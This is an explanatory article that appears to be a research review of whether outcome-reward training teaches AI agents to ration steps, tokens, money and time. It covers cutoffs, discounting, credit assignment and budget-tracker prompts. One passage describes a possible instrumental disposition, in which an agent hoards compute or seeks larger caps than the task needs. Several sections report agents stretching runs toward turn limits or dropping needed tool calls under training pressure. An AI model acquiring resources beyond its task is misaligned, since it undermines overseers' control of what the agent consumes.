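# Whether long-horizon training teaches AI agents to ration context, tool calls, compute and time

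## What it means for an agent to ration a budget

An AI agent is a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop", as Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* puts it. The model writes text, calls a tool (a search engine, a command line, a calendar), reads the result, and repeats until it stops or is stopped. These loops can get long and expensive. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) estimates that agentic coding uses about 3,500 times as many tokens as a typical single-round reasoning task. A token is a word or piece of a word, and providers bill by the token. So developers limit the steps, tokens, money or time an agent can use.

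An agent rations a limited resource when it chooses what to do next based on how much is left. An exam candidate with ten minutes left rations her time when she skips the proof and writes down the answers she is sure of. Developers often train agents on whole tasks and score only the final result, and it isn't obvious that this teaches agents to ration.

### One run, from prompt to score

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of a coding agent that has 30 turns to find and fix the bug behind failing tests in a login module. It also walks through a short session of the same kind. In the first turn, the agent runs the tests and three fail. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which now pass. It then writes a closing message with no tool call, which ends the loop. The cap counts only turns with tool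 calls, so this session would use three of the 30. With a cap of two, the agent would have read the faulty code but never edited it.

An episode is the whole run, from the first prompt to the closing message. The harness is the software around the model that executes its commands, adds the results to its input, counts the turns and ends the run at the cap. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* keeps the harness separate from the sandbox, where the commands run, and from the log of everything that happened. The model only reads and produces text, so it has to guess how much budget it has to ration unless the harness or the prompt puts the limit in the text it reads.

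An episode's horizon is the number of steps it can last before its outcome is scored. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form. At step $t$ the agent has a history $h_t$, which contains the task and every action and observation so far. It draws an action $a_t$ from its policy $\pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$, and the environment returns a new observation. After at most $T$ turns, a checking program scores the finished trajectory. For the bug-fixing agent, $T$ is 30. Long-horizon training means a large $T$, with many decisions between the prompt and the score.

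In reinforcement learning, the model makes many such runs, a program scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the moves in high-scoring runs more likely. An outcome reward scores only the end result. A common one for bug fixing comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in software projects. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) follows this convention and gives a patch 1 if it passes every test the bug had broken and breaks none that worked before, and 0 otherwise. The paper also subtracts penalties for overlong replies and failed tool calls, so its full training signal is more than an outcome reward.

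An outcome reward can also give partial credit. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) defines an all-or-nothing version and a partial-credit version, where a run that passes $m$ of $M$ tests earns $m/M$. Passing nine tests out of ten earns 0 under the all-or-nothing rule and 0.9 under partial credit. Under either rule, a fix earns the same reward at step 3 as at step 29. The step limit affects the reward only when a run hits it with the work unfinished, and whether that is enough to discourage wasted steps depends on how training spreads credit over an episode.

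### What there is to spend

The simplest budget is a limit on steps. *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which models write programs that play games against each other, allows 30 steps and one dollar per editing round and prints the running count of both after every step. The number of steps can differ from the number of tool calls. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) counts one unit per turn under a step budget, one unit per executed call under a call budget, and the full length of the output, including reasoning, under a token budget. An agent that writes one script containing five calls therefore uses one step and five calls.

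Measuring a token budget requires care about which tokens count against it. Anthropic's *Task budgets* gives the example of an agent that audits a code repository with an allowance of 100,000 tokens. In the first turn it generates 5,000 tokens, which leaves 95,000. The next turn adds a 2,800-token tool result and 4,000 tokens of reasoning and commands, which leaves 88,200. A last tool result of 1,200 tokens and a 6,000-token report leave 81,000. The developer's program resends the earlier messages with every request, because the model keeps no memory between requests, but those repeats don't count against the allowance.

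Input makes up most of the cost of coding agents, according to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* A large file that the agent opens at step 2 is billed again as input at every later step, at a discount if the provider stores repeated text. Cost therefore follows the number of tokens only loosely. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a case in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to find out what was missing. Some tools also have their own prices. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) models an agent that chooses among tools, each with its own price per call, under a hard spending limit.

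*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the budget that a model's own computation uses, chiefly tokens, from the budget that its actions commit in the world. Its warehouse simulation has three budgets of the second kind at once (dollars, weeks, and storage space measured in item-weeks). These conflict, because more stock brings in more revenue but also takes up more space. Processor hours for an agent that runs experiments would also belong to the second kind.

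Time passes whether or not the agent does anything. A four-minute test suite uses up four minutes but hardly any tokens. Designers have to choose whether to limit wall-clock time or only the time agents spend working. Docker's agent software counts only working time because, according to its documentation, a wall-clock limit could run out while the user is on a coffee break. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) instead stops a run after 2,400 seconds of wall time, and also sets limits of 120 commands, five dollars, and 120 seconds for any single command. When a run has several limits, the one that most constrains the agent can change along the way.

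Unlike all of these budgets, context space loses value before it runs out, and an agent can get some of it back. The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, instructions, tool definitions, the conversation, tool results and the reply in progress all count toward it. Most of the company's current models have a window of a million tokens, and the rest have 200,000. Accuracy and recall decline as the window fills. In compaction, the harness (or the model, at the harness's request) replaces the older part of the history with a summary, and the run continues in the freed space. The summary leaves out detail, and nobody can be sure which line of a log a later step will need. Once the harness drops a line, the agent can recover it only if a copy exists outside the window.

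Compaction gives back no tokens, dollars or minutes. If the auditing agent above had its 19,000 tokens of history squeezed into a page, its window would be nearly empty again and its allowance would still stand at 81,000. (Even this depends on bookkeeping. The server has no record of spending from before a compaction, so the developer has to pass the remaining figure along or the countdown starts afresh.)

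Harnesses also differ in what they do when a budget runs out. A turn cap in Anthropic's software ends the run with an error and no final answer. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a training recipe for coding agents, a run that exhausts its budget has to submit its code as it stands, and that code is then tested. Anthropic's task budget is only advisory, so the model can overrun it. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a spending cap on Anthropic's hosted agents that pauses the session, with its files intact, until someone raises the limit. When a person can raise the cap, the agent can ask for more instead of only managing what it has.

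### Three abilities that look alike

An agent that finishes within its budget may have done one of several quite different things, and the least demanding is just to stay under the limit. Lamb and colleagues measure this as natural compliance, the probability that an episode's total cost $C$ comes in at or below the stated budget $b$ when nothing cuts the agent off. That last condition is essential, because otherwise the harness does the complying. Still, an agent that gives up at step 1 complies perfectly. Their companion measure, within-budget success, therefore also requires a solved task:

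$$\text{compliance}(b) = \Pr(C \le b), \qquad \text{success}(b) = \Pr(\text{solved and } C \le b).$$

Success within budget is better evidence of rationing, but it is still weak. An agent that takes about twelve steps on every task will look disciplined under any budget of fifteen or more, even if it ignores the budget.

Dividing a limited budget well across the parts of a task is harder, and this is what rationing properly means. Suppose the bug-fixing agent has a plausible patch at step 20. With ten steps left, it should probably run the full test suite and look for other code that depends on the change, but with two left it should run the most relevant test and submit. Evidence for this ability has to come from how the agent uses its budget. It should use more on hard tasks than easy ones, check and explore less when little remains, and get a better result than it would by ignoring the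 budget. Rationing depends partly on forecasting how much the remaining work will require. Lin and colleagues test this by replaying recorded runs to a model and asking it at each turn to give a range for the budget it still needs or to say that the task has become impossible. This usefully isolates forecasting, but a model might forecast accurately and still use its budget badly.

An agent with an instrumental disposition would value resources beyond any one task. It would tend to conserve, secure or extend them because they help with almost any goal, as theories of instrumental goals predict for many kinds of capable agents. An agent can allocate a budget well without this disposition. In the bug-fixing run, unused steps have no use once the episode ends, so an agent that only rations has no reason to save steps that would improve the patch, or to want a bigger allowance once the task is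 done. Evidence for the disposition would be behaviour that the task doesn't explain, such as hoarding compute after finishing or seeking a higher cap that the work doesn't need. The evidence would be stronger if the behaviour extended to resources that were never part of training.

An agent that is following instructions can easily be mistaken for one that rations on its own. The *CodeClash* prompt tells models that their memory won't survive into the next round and urges them to leave scripts and notes so they don't repeat work. A model that spends five steps doing this to save twenty later has used its steps well, but it has also done what the prompt told it to do.

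### Changing only what is left

The basic test for rationing is to hold the task fixed, change only the remaining budget, and see whether behaviour changes in a useful way. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) does this with web search. The prompt gives the model a total budget of $10,000 for 500 questions, the price of a search, and the number of questions answered and searches made so far, then asks whether it wants to search for the current question. The price ranges from nothing to the entire budget. At $100 a search, a model that has made 40 searches has 60 left, and if 200 questions are still to come, it should save them for questions it can't answer from memory. One variant of the prompt states the number of searches left and another leaves the model to work it out, which distinguishes models that can't compute the number from models that can't use it.

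In multi-step tasks, the remaining budget changes as the agent acts. Lamb and colleagues track it with $b_{t+1} = b_t - \kappa(a_t)$, where $b_t$ is the budget left at turn $t$ and $\kappa(a_t)$ is the amount the action uses. They write both the total and the remaining budget into the agent's input at every turn. Text of this kind is a remaining-budget signal. The researchers can then give the agent the same tasks under different stated budgets.

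Comparing success rates across budgets is not enough to show that an agent rations. Zhu and colleagues also rerun the same tasks with different turn limits, to find out when trained models beat untrained ones, but almost any agent would be expected to succeed more often under a looser limit, because the harness cuts off fewer unfinished runs. A sharper comparison uses two sets of runs on the same tasks, telling the agent it has ten steps in one set and thirty in the other, and stops both at step ten. If the agent solves more tasks when told it has ten steps, the number helped. If it solves the same tasks with the same moves, it ignored the number, no matter how often its reasoning mentioned it. If it solves fewer, it reacted to the budget without rationing it.

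Most of what follows addresses two questions, and answering one doesn't settle the other. The first is whether rewarding outcomes over long episodes is enough to produce rationing in this sense, or whether the reward has to include a budget. The second is whether trained agents that do ration have learned a narrow skill that works only for the kinds of limit and task they trained on, or an instrumental disposition that would also appear where nobody set a budget.

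## How an outcome reward can put a price on resources

If a coding agent is trained on an all-or-nothing outcome reward and no limit ever interrupts it, its average reward is the share of bugs it fixes. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) points out that, without discounting, the expected return of any model whose only reward comes from a final check equals its probability of success. Training therefore favors a policy that fixes 61% of bugs in eighty steps over one that fixes 60% in eight.

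Three things can give the agent a reason to use fewer resources. A cutoff makes an episode fail if it runs over its limit. A discount factor shrinks the reward for late success. A penalty term subtracts something for every step, token or dollar. A discount or a flat penalty penalizes a step equally whether the agent has two left or two hundred, but under a cutoff the value of a step depends on how many remain, which gives the agent a reason to ration them.

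### Cutoffs, discounts and cost terms

Almost every training set-up has a cutoff. *SWE-Master* stops a run at 150 turns, 5,400 seconds or 108,000 tokens of context. How much a cutoff discourages waste depends on how the training code handles the runs that hit it. Early in reinforcement learning, about 20% of runs hit a limit without submitting anything, and all of them scored zero. When the researchers tested the code these runs had left behind, 24.3% of them had already fixed the bug. The agent had kept writing and rewriting tests instead of submitting. Average reward fell and training eventually collapsed, so the researchers added the forced submission described earlier, with half credit for a working fix.

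Training code commonly discards runs that outgrow the context window, on the grounds that they add noise. This can accidentally remove the penalty for running out of context. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns against the practice because the discarded runs in its experiments were often ones where the agent was stuck in a repetitive loop. Without those runs, the agent is not penalized for looping and may loop more as training goes on.

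A discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, multiplies the reward once for every step before it arrives. At $\gamma = 0.99$, ten extra steps reduce the reward by about 10% ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$). *IterResearch* (2025) trained a research agent at 0.995, where ten extra steps reduce the reward by about 5%, and its runs were 5.7% shorter on average. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* describes a similar method. In a correct run of $T$ steps with outcome reward $r$, step $i$ receives $r\gamma^{T-i}$, so early steps earn more in a short correct run than in a long one.

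The clearest demonstration is a guessing game in *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), a collection of training environments for agents. A small model had to find a hidden number between 1 and 50, and after each guess it was told whether the number was larger or smaller. Lowering the discount factor $\gamma$ made games shorter, and the number of turns converged to about 5.6, which the researchers calculate is the figure for binary search. However, nearly all frameworks for training language models set $\gamma$ to 1, which means no discounting, according to the review *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026).

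Discounting can also go wrong by making an agent hasty. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$ and its successes take $L$ steps on average, Ayoub and colleagues show that for $\gamma$ near 1 its discounted value is roughly

$$p\,\bigl(1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\bigr).$$

When the discount factor $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the best policy is the shortest of the most successful ones. At lower values, training starts to favor faster policies that fail more often. For example, an agent that fixes 62% of bugs in 30 steps has a higher value than one that fixes 60% in 20 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.999 (0.602 against 0.589), but a lower value when $\gamma$ is 0.99 (0.463 against 0.496). How close $\gamma$ must be to 1 depends on the task and the model. In experiments on mathematics problems that discounted only the reasoning tokens, answers got substantially shorter with no loss of accuracy.

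A small fixed penalty per step is equivalent to a discount in the setting that Ayoub and colleagues study. In practice the two can behave differently, because a discount leaves the reward for a failed run at zero whatever its length, while a step penalty makes a long failure worse than a short one. If success earns a reward of 1 and each turn carries a penalty of 0.01, an agent with a one-in-four chance of succeeding in 30 turns does better by giving up immediately. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this objection to step penalties, and adds that no single penalty suits problems that need answers of different lengths. In *Kevin* (2025), a project that trained models to write programs for graphics processors, researchers tried a length penalty and the model stopped writing out any reasoning within ten training steps.

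### The budget as part of the problem

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for what follows each action, and a reward. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything needed to predict what comes next. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each action and a limit $\beta$ on the total. In the notation of Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, who credit the idea to Beutler and Ross in 1985 and to Altman's 1999 treatment, the agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

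$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[G_r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[G_c] \le \beta,$$

where $G_r$ is the discounted sum of rewards and $G_c$ the discounted sum of costs.

This has two drawbacks for an agent with a hard limit. The designer has to choose $\beta$ before training, so an agent trained with a limit of 30 steps hasn't learned what to do with 12. The constraint also applies only to the average, so an agent can meet a 30-step limit by using 10 steps on half its episodes and 50 on the other half. That may be fine for a company's monthly bill, but not if the harness stops every run at 30.

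Budgeted Markov decision processes, which Boutilier and Lu introduced in 2016, deal with the first drawback by making the budget an input. The policy takes the state and the budget $\beta$ as inputs and returns an action and the budget for the next step. Carrara and colleagues define the optimal policy by strict priority: it keeps expected cost within $\beta$, then maximizes reward, then minimizes expected cost among policies that tie on reward. An outcome reward alone doesn't favor the lower-cost policy in a tie. The budget still limits only the average cost. If one action has an expected cost of 2, a better one has an expected cost of 6 and the budget is 5, the optimal policy takes the better action three times out of four.

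Under a hard limit the agent doesn't choose its next budget, because that follows from what it just spent, by the rule $b_{t+1} = b_t - \kappa(a_t)$ from the previous section. Lamb and colleagues write the policy as

$$\pi(a_t \mid x, h_t, b_t, B_0),$$

where $x$ is the task, $h_t$ the history so far, $b_t$ what remains and $B_0$ the starting allowance. The agent can then respond both to the amount left and to the fraction left. They don't discount, so in their experiments (which compare eleven training objectives) any pressure to finish early has to come from the budget.

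### Why the agent has to see what is left

A cutoff isn't enough by itself to teach an agent when to hurry if the agent can't observe the time remaining, as Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues explain in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Under a time limit, the same situation leads to different futures at step 3 and at step 29, so the remaining time is part of the state. An agent that can't observe it has to treat the two situations as one. The cutoff then appears random to the agent, and it learns a single compromise for both.

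Their smallest example has two states. The agent starts in state A, where waiting earns nothing and jumping to state B earns 1. Once in B, the agent can't leave and loses 1 on every later step. The best plan is to wait until the last moment and then jump. An agent that sees the clock learns this easily, but without the clock, the best an agent can do is stay in A forever and earn nothing.

Another of their examples, a car stuck in a queue some slots away from its exit, looks more like a working agent's problem. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but has a 10% chance of a crash, which ends the episode. Suppose the car is one slot from the exit, and assume that overtaking leaves it in place the remaining 10% of the time. With one step left it should overtake, since 0.8 beats 0.5. With two steps left it should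 wait and overtake only if the wait fails, which succeeds with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.90$, against 0.88 for overtaking right away. The best action therefore depends on the time left, even when the car's position is the same. Pardo and colleagues found that an agent given the remaining time learned to make this kind of adjustment, while agents without it learned various worse strategies, depending on the random seed. Across 19 simulated robot-control tasks, adding the remaining time to the input significantly improved performance and stability. A hopping robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out.

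Unlike these, a language-model agent can usually read its whole history, so it can count its own steps. Pardo and colleagues note that if the limit never varies, elapsed time is enough to work out the time remaining. This makes results easy to misread. An agent that always trains with a cap of 150 turns could learn to wrap up at around turn 140 by counting, and that habit would be useless under a cap of 40. *SWE-Master* prints the number of steps remaining after every turn, but its training cap is always 150, so the agent never has to distinguish between budgets. To learn rationing in the full sense, the agent needs budgets that vary between episodes and a way to see them.

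### What knowing the budget is worth

Even then, there may not be much to learn from. Suppose a task has two parts and both must succeed. Each call to a tool succeeds with probability 0.5 on the first part and 0.2 on the second, and the agent has to buy all its calls in advance. With $n$ calls in total, $m$ of them on the first part, the chance of success is

$$(1-0.5^{m})(1-0.8^{\,n-m}).$$

Half of the episodes allow 6 calls and half allow 12.

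| Calls on the first part | Success with 6 calls | Success with 12 calls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.443 | 0.669 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.427 | 0.758 | 0.592 |
| 4 | 0.338 | 0.780 | 0.559 |

With a budget of 6 calls, the best split is 2 for the first part and 4 for the second. With 12, it is 4 and 8. An agent that knows its budget can use the best split each time and averages 0.612. An agent that doesn't know its budget has to choose one number of calls for the first part and use whatever is left on the second. Its best choice is 3, which is not optimal for either budget but still averages 0.592.

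The implicit price of a call is the success probability the agent would lose by having one fewer. Going from 5 calls to 6 raises the best achievable success rate by 7.7 percentage points, going from 11 to 12 raises it by 3.9, and going from 23 to 24 raises it by about half a point. The cutoff therefore sets a price that falls as the budget grows, which no fixed discount would reproduce. But an agent that reads its budget gains only 2 points over one that follows a sensible compromise without reading it, because the compromise already achieves 97% of the best possible success rate. Telling the two agents apart by their success rates, at the usual threshold of two standard errors, would take roughly 5,000 runs of each. Training doesn't run this test, but it has to find the same small difference under the same noise.

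If the agent can see the result of each call before making the next, knowing the budget doesn't help, because the agent should work on the first part until it succeeds and then switch to the second, whatever the limit. Success rises to 0.574 with 6 calls and 0.886 with 12. Many agent tasks are partly like this, since an agent that still needs a fix should look for one however many steps it has. Knowing the budget helps when the agent has to commit before it knows the result, can choose between a quick risky option and a slow safe one (as in the queue of cars), or has something worth handing in before the cutoff. An outcome reward can teach rationing only on tasks with enough of these situations.

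### One score for every token

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method for language models, compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, and the algorithm makes every token of an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose an agent makes four attempts to fix the same bug, each capped at 30 turns. Run A fixes the bug in 12 turns. Run B fixes it in 28, ten of which it uses to reread files. Run C finds the faulty function by turn 8, then gets stuck on an unrelated test until the harness stops it. Run D spends all 30 turns on a failing installation.

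| Run | Turns | Advantage, outcome reward only | Advantage, discount of 0.99 per turn | Advantage, cost of 0.01 per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fixed | 12 | +0.50 | +0.48 | +0.63 |
| B, fixed | 28 | +0.50 | +0.34 | +0.47 |
| C, cut off | 30 | −0.50 | −0.41 | −0.55 |
| D, cut off | 30 | −0.50 | −0.41 | −0.55 |

Under the outcome reward, the four runs score 1, 1, 0 and 0, averaging 0.5. Run B's ten wasted turns get an advantage of +0.50, the same as the edit that fixed the bug. Run C's good diagnostic work gets −0.50, the same as the time it lost afterwards. (The original form of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which here would make the advantages +1 and −1.) A discount or a cost term favours A over B, but only as whole runs. B's rereading still gets a positive advantage, and neither identifies the turns that made B slow.

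Over many groups these errors partly average out. Training makes rereading less likely if it appears more often in failures than in successes, as it should if it sometimes causes a run to hit the cap. But if rereading lowers the chance of success by only one percentage point, it would take about 20,000 runs with the habit and 20,000 without to see the difference clearly, by the same calculation as before. If all four runs had fixed the bug, every advantage in the outcome column would be zero. An agent therefore learns nothing about saving resources from the tasks it always solves, which are the ones where it could most safely use less.

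The update also depends on how the trainer handles cut-off runs. *ScienceIDE* (2026), which trains agents on scientific software, counts them in the group average but excludes their tokens from the update. Under that rule, runs A and B would still get +0.50, but the update would not directly discourage the moves that led C and D to the cap. If the trainer instead discards C and D entirely, the average over the remaining runs is 1, so A and B get 0 and the agent learns nothing from the group.

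The original GRPO can also affect run length because it averages each run's update over its tokens. Each token in a failed run of 40,000 tokens is therefore penalized a quarter as much as each token in a failed run of 10,000. Lamb and colleagues explain that this can lead to longer failed runs. They use a variant called Dr. GRPO that leaves out the averaging, and *SWE-Master* replaces it with division by a fixed constant.

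Liu and colleagues trace the blunt credit to treating a whole interaction as one action. This makes GRPO usable for long episodes, but it gives up separate credit for each turn, and they say it effectively fixes the discount at 1, which removes the incentive to solve problems quickly. A trainer can restore that incentive by shrinking the final score according to length before comparing runs, as Ayoub and colleagues do. Separate credit for each turn is harder to restore. One remedy is a critic, a second network that estimates the final score from any point in the run, so that a turn earns credit only if it raises the estimate. Without a discount, though, even a perfect critic gives a wasted turn exactly zero credit unless that turn makes the cutoff more likely to affect the final score.

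### Pressure towards the cap

An undiscounted outcome reward can also encourage an agent to use more resources. If one more test run raises the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, the reward favours running it, however much time or compute it takes. Where more reasoning and tool calls help, training should increase their use until the agent reaches the cap.

Several recent projects report growth of this kind. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained an agent to work in a Linux terminal, with an undiscounted reward at the end of each run equal to the number of tests passed divided by 20. During training, tool-call turns rose from 10.4 per run to about 20.7, and run length rose from 11,500 tokens to roughly 18,300. Both curves flattened after about step 60 of the 110 leading up to the best checkpoint, while scores on a separate benchmark kept rising, so the researchers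 conclude that the extra turns helped the agent pass more tests and weren't padding. That seems right for this training run, but it didn't hold for all of them. In experiments with a smaller model, turn counts grew out of control, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the incentive to prolong a run to pass more tests. Turns grew past 50 even with an additive length penalty. In the successful training run, too, the added turns contributed to timeouts.

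*SWE-Master* gives the clearest example of an agent moving towards its turn limit. After imitation training alone, the agent tended to submit early. After reinforcement learning, its runs clustered at 120 to 140 of the 150 turns allowed, with many more test runs and edits, and it solved 61.4% of problems, up from 57.8%. The agent saw its remaining steps at every turn and lost half its reward if it was cut off. It appears to have learned to stop just short of the limit, which is useful, but to use nearly all its turns before that.

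*ASTRA* (2026) trained tool-using agents from the same starting point under different rewards. When the reward was only the share of sub-tasks solved, the number of turns exploded and training collapsed. When it was only sub-tasks solved per call, turns dropped sharply because the agent avoided calling tools. The reward that worked combines the two. With $\hat n$ of $n$ sub-tasks solved in $c$ calls, it simplifies to about $2\hat n/(n+c)$, so solving all four of four sub-tasks earns 1.0 with four calls and 0.67 with eight. This reward explicitly penalizes extra calls, which makes the agent economical whatever its budget.

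*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, points out that long runs finish later and so land in later training batches. A curve of average run length per batch can therefore change even when the agent's behaviour on any given task has not.

Consumption also falls in many cases. The coding agent in *FrogNano* (2026) went from 52.2 tool calls per run to 38.6 over training, mostly by cutting general shell commands. In *GlyphBench* (2026), a model trained on games gave shorter answers on reasoning problems, averaging 7,700 tokens, down from about 12,100. It hit the 32,000-token cap 6.54% of the time, down from 22.55%. *RL in the Wild* (2025) also found that tool calls became less frequent during training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that its model's answers shrank, whereas the thinking time of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, another reasoning model, rose steadily in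 training. The paper suggests that shorter answers may help a model finish within its token limit.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) explains both patterns by proposing that training moves answer length towards whatever earns the most reward within the cap. An unfinished answer scores zero, so when the cap is tight, comparing a group of attempts first separates those that finished from those that didn't. A model whose answers start out too long for the cap learns to write shorter ones, and a model with room to spare learns to write longer ones. The researchers tested this by giving untrained models more tokens. With the larger allowance, these models solved most of the problems on which the trained versions had done better under a tight budget, so a good part of the gain from training came from finishing in time. Models trained under a long cap wrote longer answers and then finished less often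 when the budget was tight. If they had learned to ration, they would have shortened their answers to fit the budget.

Lower consumption can also mean that a model has learned to skip tool calls it needs, as happened in *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026). A small model trained with a standard outcome-reward recipe increasingly answered without using its tools, even as its training accuracy improved. A method designed to preserve tool use did better on held-out problems.

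The most direct check is to train on success alone, with the budget stated in the prompt but without cutting the agent off when it reaches that budget. Lamb and colleagues trained their control agent this way. It used more resources on harder tasks, but at a given difficulty it used about the same amount whatever budget the prompt stated.

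## What agents do with a stated budget before any budget training

A language model can read the words "three searches left" without budget training, and it might respond to them sensibly, although Lamb and colleagues' control agent ignored its stated budget. Tests of off-the-shelf models gave mixed results. Showing the budget sometimes raised success a lot, and sometimes the agent treated it as an amount to use up.

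### Agents that stop too early

Some agents leave most of their budget unspent. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web agents a search tool and a tool for opening pages, each with its own call limit. A run ended when the agent reached either limit. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that take persistent browsing to answer. The agent got 10.3% right with 10 calls per tool, 10.5% with 30 and 12.6% with 100. It made 13.8 searches per question under the limit of 30 and only 14.2 under the limit of 100. It stopped because it had found an answer that seemed good enough or because it was stuck, and nothing in its input showed that it had calls left.

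Their simplest remedy, the Budget Tracker, adds two pieces of text to the prompt and needs no training. The first is a set of guidelines that depend on how much of the budget is left. With at least 70% left, the agent should send three to five varied queries at once and open two or three pages. Between 30% and 70%, it should send two or three queries that are more precise, and between 10% and 30%, only one query. Below 10%, it should avoid the nearly exhausted tool unless a call is essential, and answer "None" if it can't resolve the question. The second piece appears after every tool result and lists the calls used and remaining for each tool.

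The tracker raised average accuracy for all three models tested (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) on all three search benchmarks. Most gains were one to three points, and some were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The researchers also tried the tracker on customer-service conversations (the retail part of τ²-bench) and on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

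| Task and model | Call limit | Success without tracker | Success with tracker | Calls without | Calls with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per tool | 10.3% | 12.8% | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Bug fixing, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% | 46.0 | 45.7 |
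| Bug fixing, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 53.6 | 55.1 |

The tracker's largest gain is on bug fixing with a limit of 50 calls, where success rose by 18.6 points and the number of calls hardly changed. An agent that averages 46 calls under that limit must often hit it. Raising the limit to 60 was enough to lift success without the tracker to 53.2%. So the tracker probably helped mainly by getting the agent to finish and submit a patch before the cutoff.

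Rationing can't explain the customer-service result at 50 calls. The agent without a tracker averaged 6.59 calls and had the same success rate under limits of 30 and 50, so neither limit was affecting it. The tracker still added four points. The gain may come from the guidelines, or just from a prompt that encourages thoroughness. The researchers didn't test the running count without the guidelines, so we can't tell how much the count itself helps.

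To compare costs, Liu and colleagues add up the price of tokens and the price of tool calls:

$$C = c_{\text{token}} + \sum_i c_i P_i,$$

where $c_{\text{token}}$ is what the provider charges for the tokens, $c_i$ is the number of calls to tool $i$, and $P_i$ is the price of a call, which they set at $0.001 for both tools. With a limit of 100, the agent without a tracker made 15.6 calls per question, worth 1.6 cents, and cost 9.9 cents in all. Tokens therefore made up more than 80% of the cost. With only 10 calls per tool, the agent with a tracker matched that accuracy (12.8% against 12.6%) for 6.8 cents. But the agent without a tracker cost just 5.2 cents under the same limit of 10. The tracker led the agent to use more of a small budget and to use it better.

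### One cycle of BATS

BATS (Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling), a fuller system, adds planning and verification steps that also see the remaining budget. For example, an agent might have 100 calls per tool to find a novelist who taught chemistry, was born in a port town and set a first book in a lighthouse.

The agent first sorts the clues, using broad ones (a novelist who taught chemistry) to find candidates and narrow ones (the lighthouse) to check them, because a search that starts from a narrow detail can use up many calls and find nobody. It then writes a plan as a branching checklist, marking each step as pending, done, failed or partly done and noting the calls it used. Failed steps stay on the list so that the agent doesn't repeat them. At every turn, the harness shows the agent its remaining budget, and the agent updates the plan and either calls a tool or proposes an answer.

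Say it proposes a novelist after 20 searches and 3 page visits. A verification prompt then goes through the clues one at a time and marks each as satisfied, contradicted or unverifiable. The model chooses one of three outcomes:

- It declares success if the novelist fits every clue.
- It continues if a few clues remain unverified, the approach looks sound and enough budget is left to check them.
- It pivots to a new approach if a clue contradicts the answer, if searches keep failing, or if too little budget remains to repair the current approach.

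If an agent hasn't verified a birthplace, that is a reason to continue its current approach when it has 80 searches left, but a reason to switch to a new one when it has three. It isn't obvious that switching is better with so few left, since a new approach also needs searches. When the agent switches, a summary of what it tried and why that failed replaces the history.

After a success, the harness stores the answer and starts another attempt with the remaining calls. It repeats this until it reaches one tool's call limit, and then a model picks the best verified answer.

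With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 100 calls per tool, BATS answered 24.6% of BrowseComp questions, compared with 12.6% for the standard agent. It scored 46.0% against 31.5% on the benchmark's Chinese counterpart, and 27.0% against 20.5% on search questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. But it used 87 searches and 14 page visits per BrowseComp question, at a cost of about $1.10, roughly eleven times that of the standard agent.

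A fairer comparison is with an agent that also uses its whole budget, making independent attempts and taking a majority vote. BATS did better than this voting agent at every budget tested. On the Chinese benchmark, a version of BATS that stopped at its first verified answer scored about 37% at $0.23 a question, while the voting agent needed more than $0.50 for a similar score.

The early-stopping version scored 18.7% on BrowseComp, so about half of the full system's gain over the standard agent came from using the rest of the budget after it had a verified answer. Removing the planning step reduced the early-stopping version's score to 17.0%, and removing verification reduced it to 15.4%. Without either, it scored 14.6%, the same as the standard agent with the tracker alone. The budget helps the model choose between approaches within an attempt, but the harness keeps the agent going until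 the limit.

### Agents that recognise a dead end and keep searching

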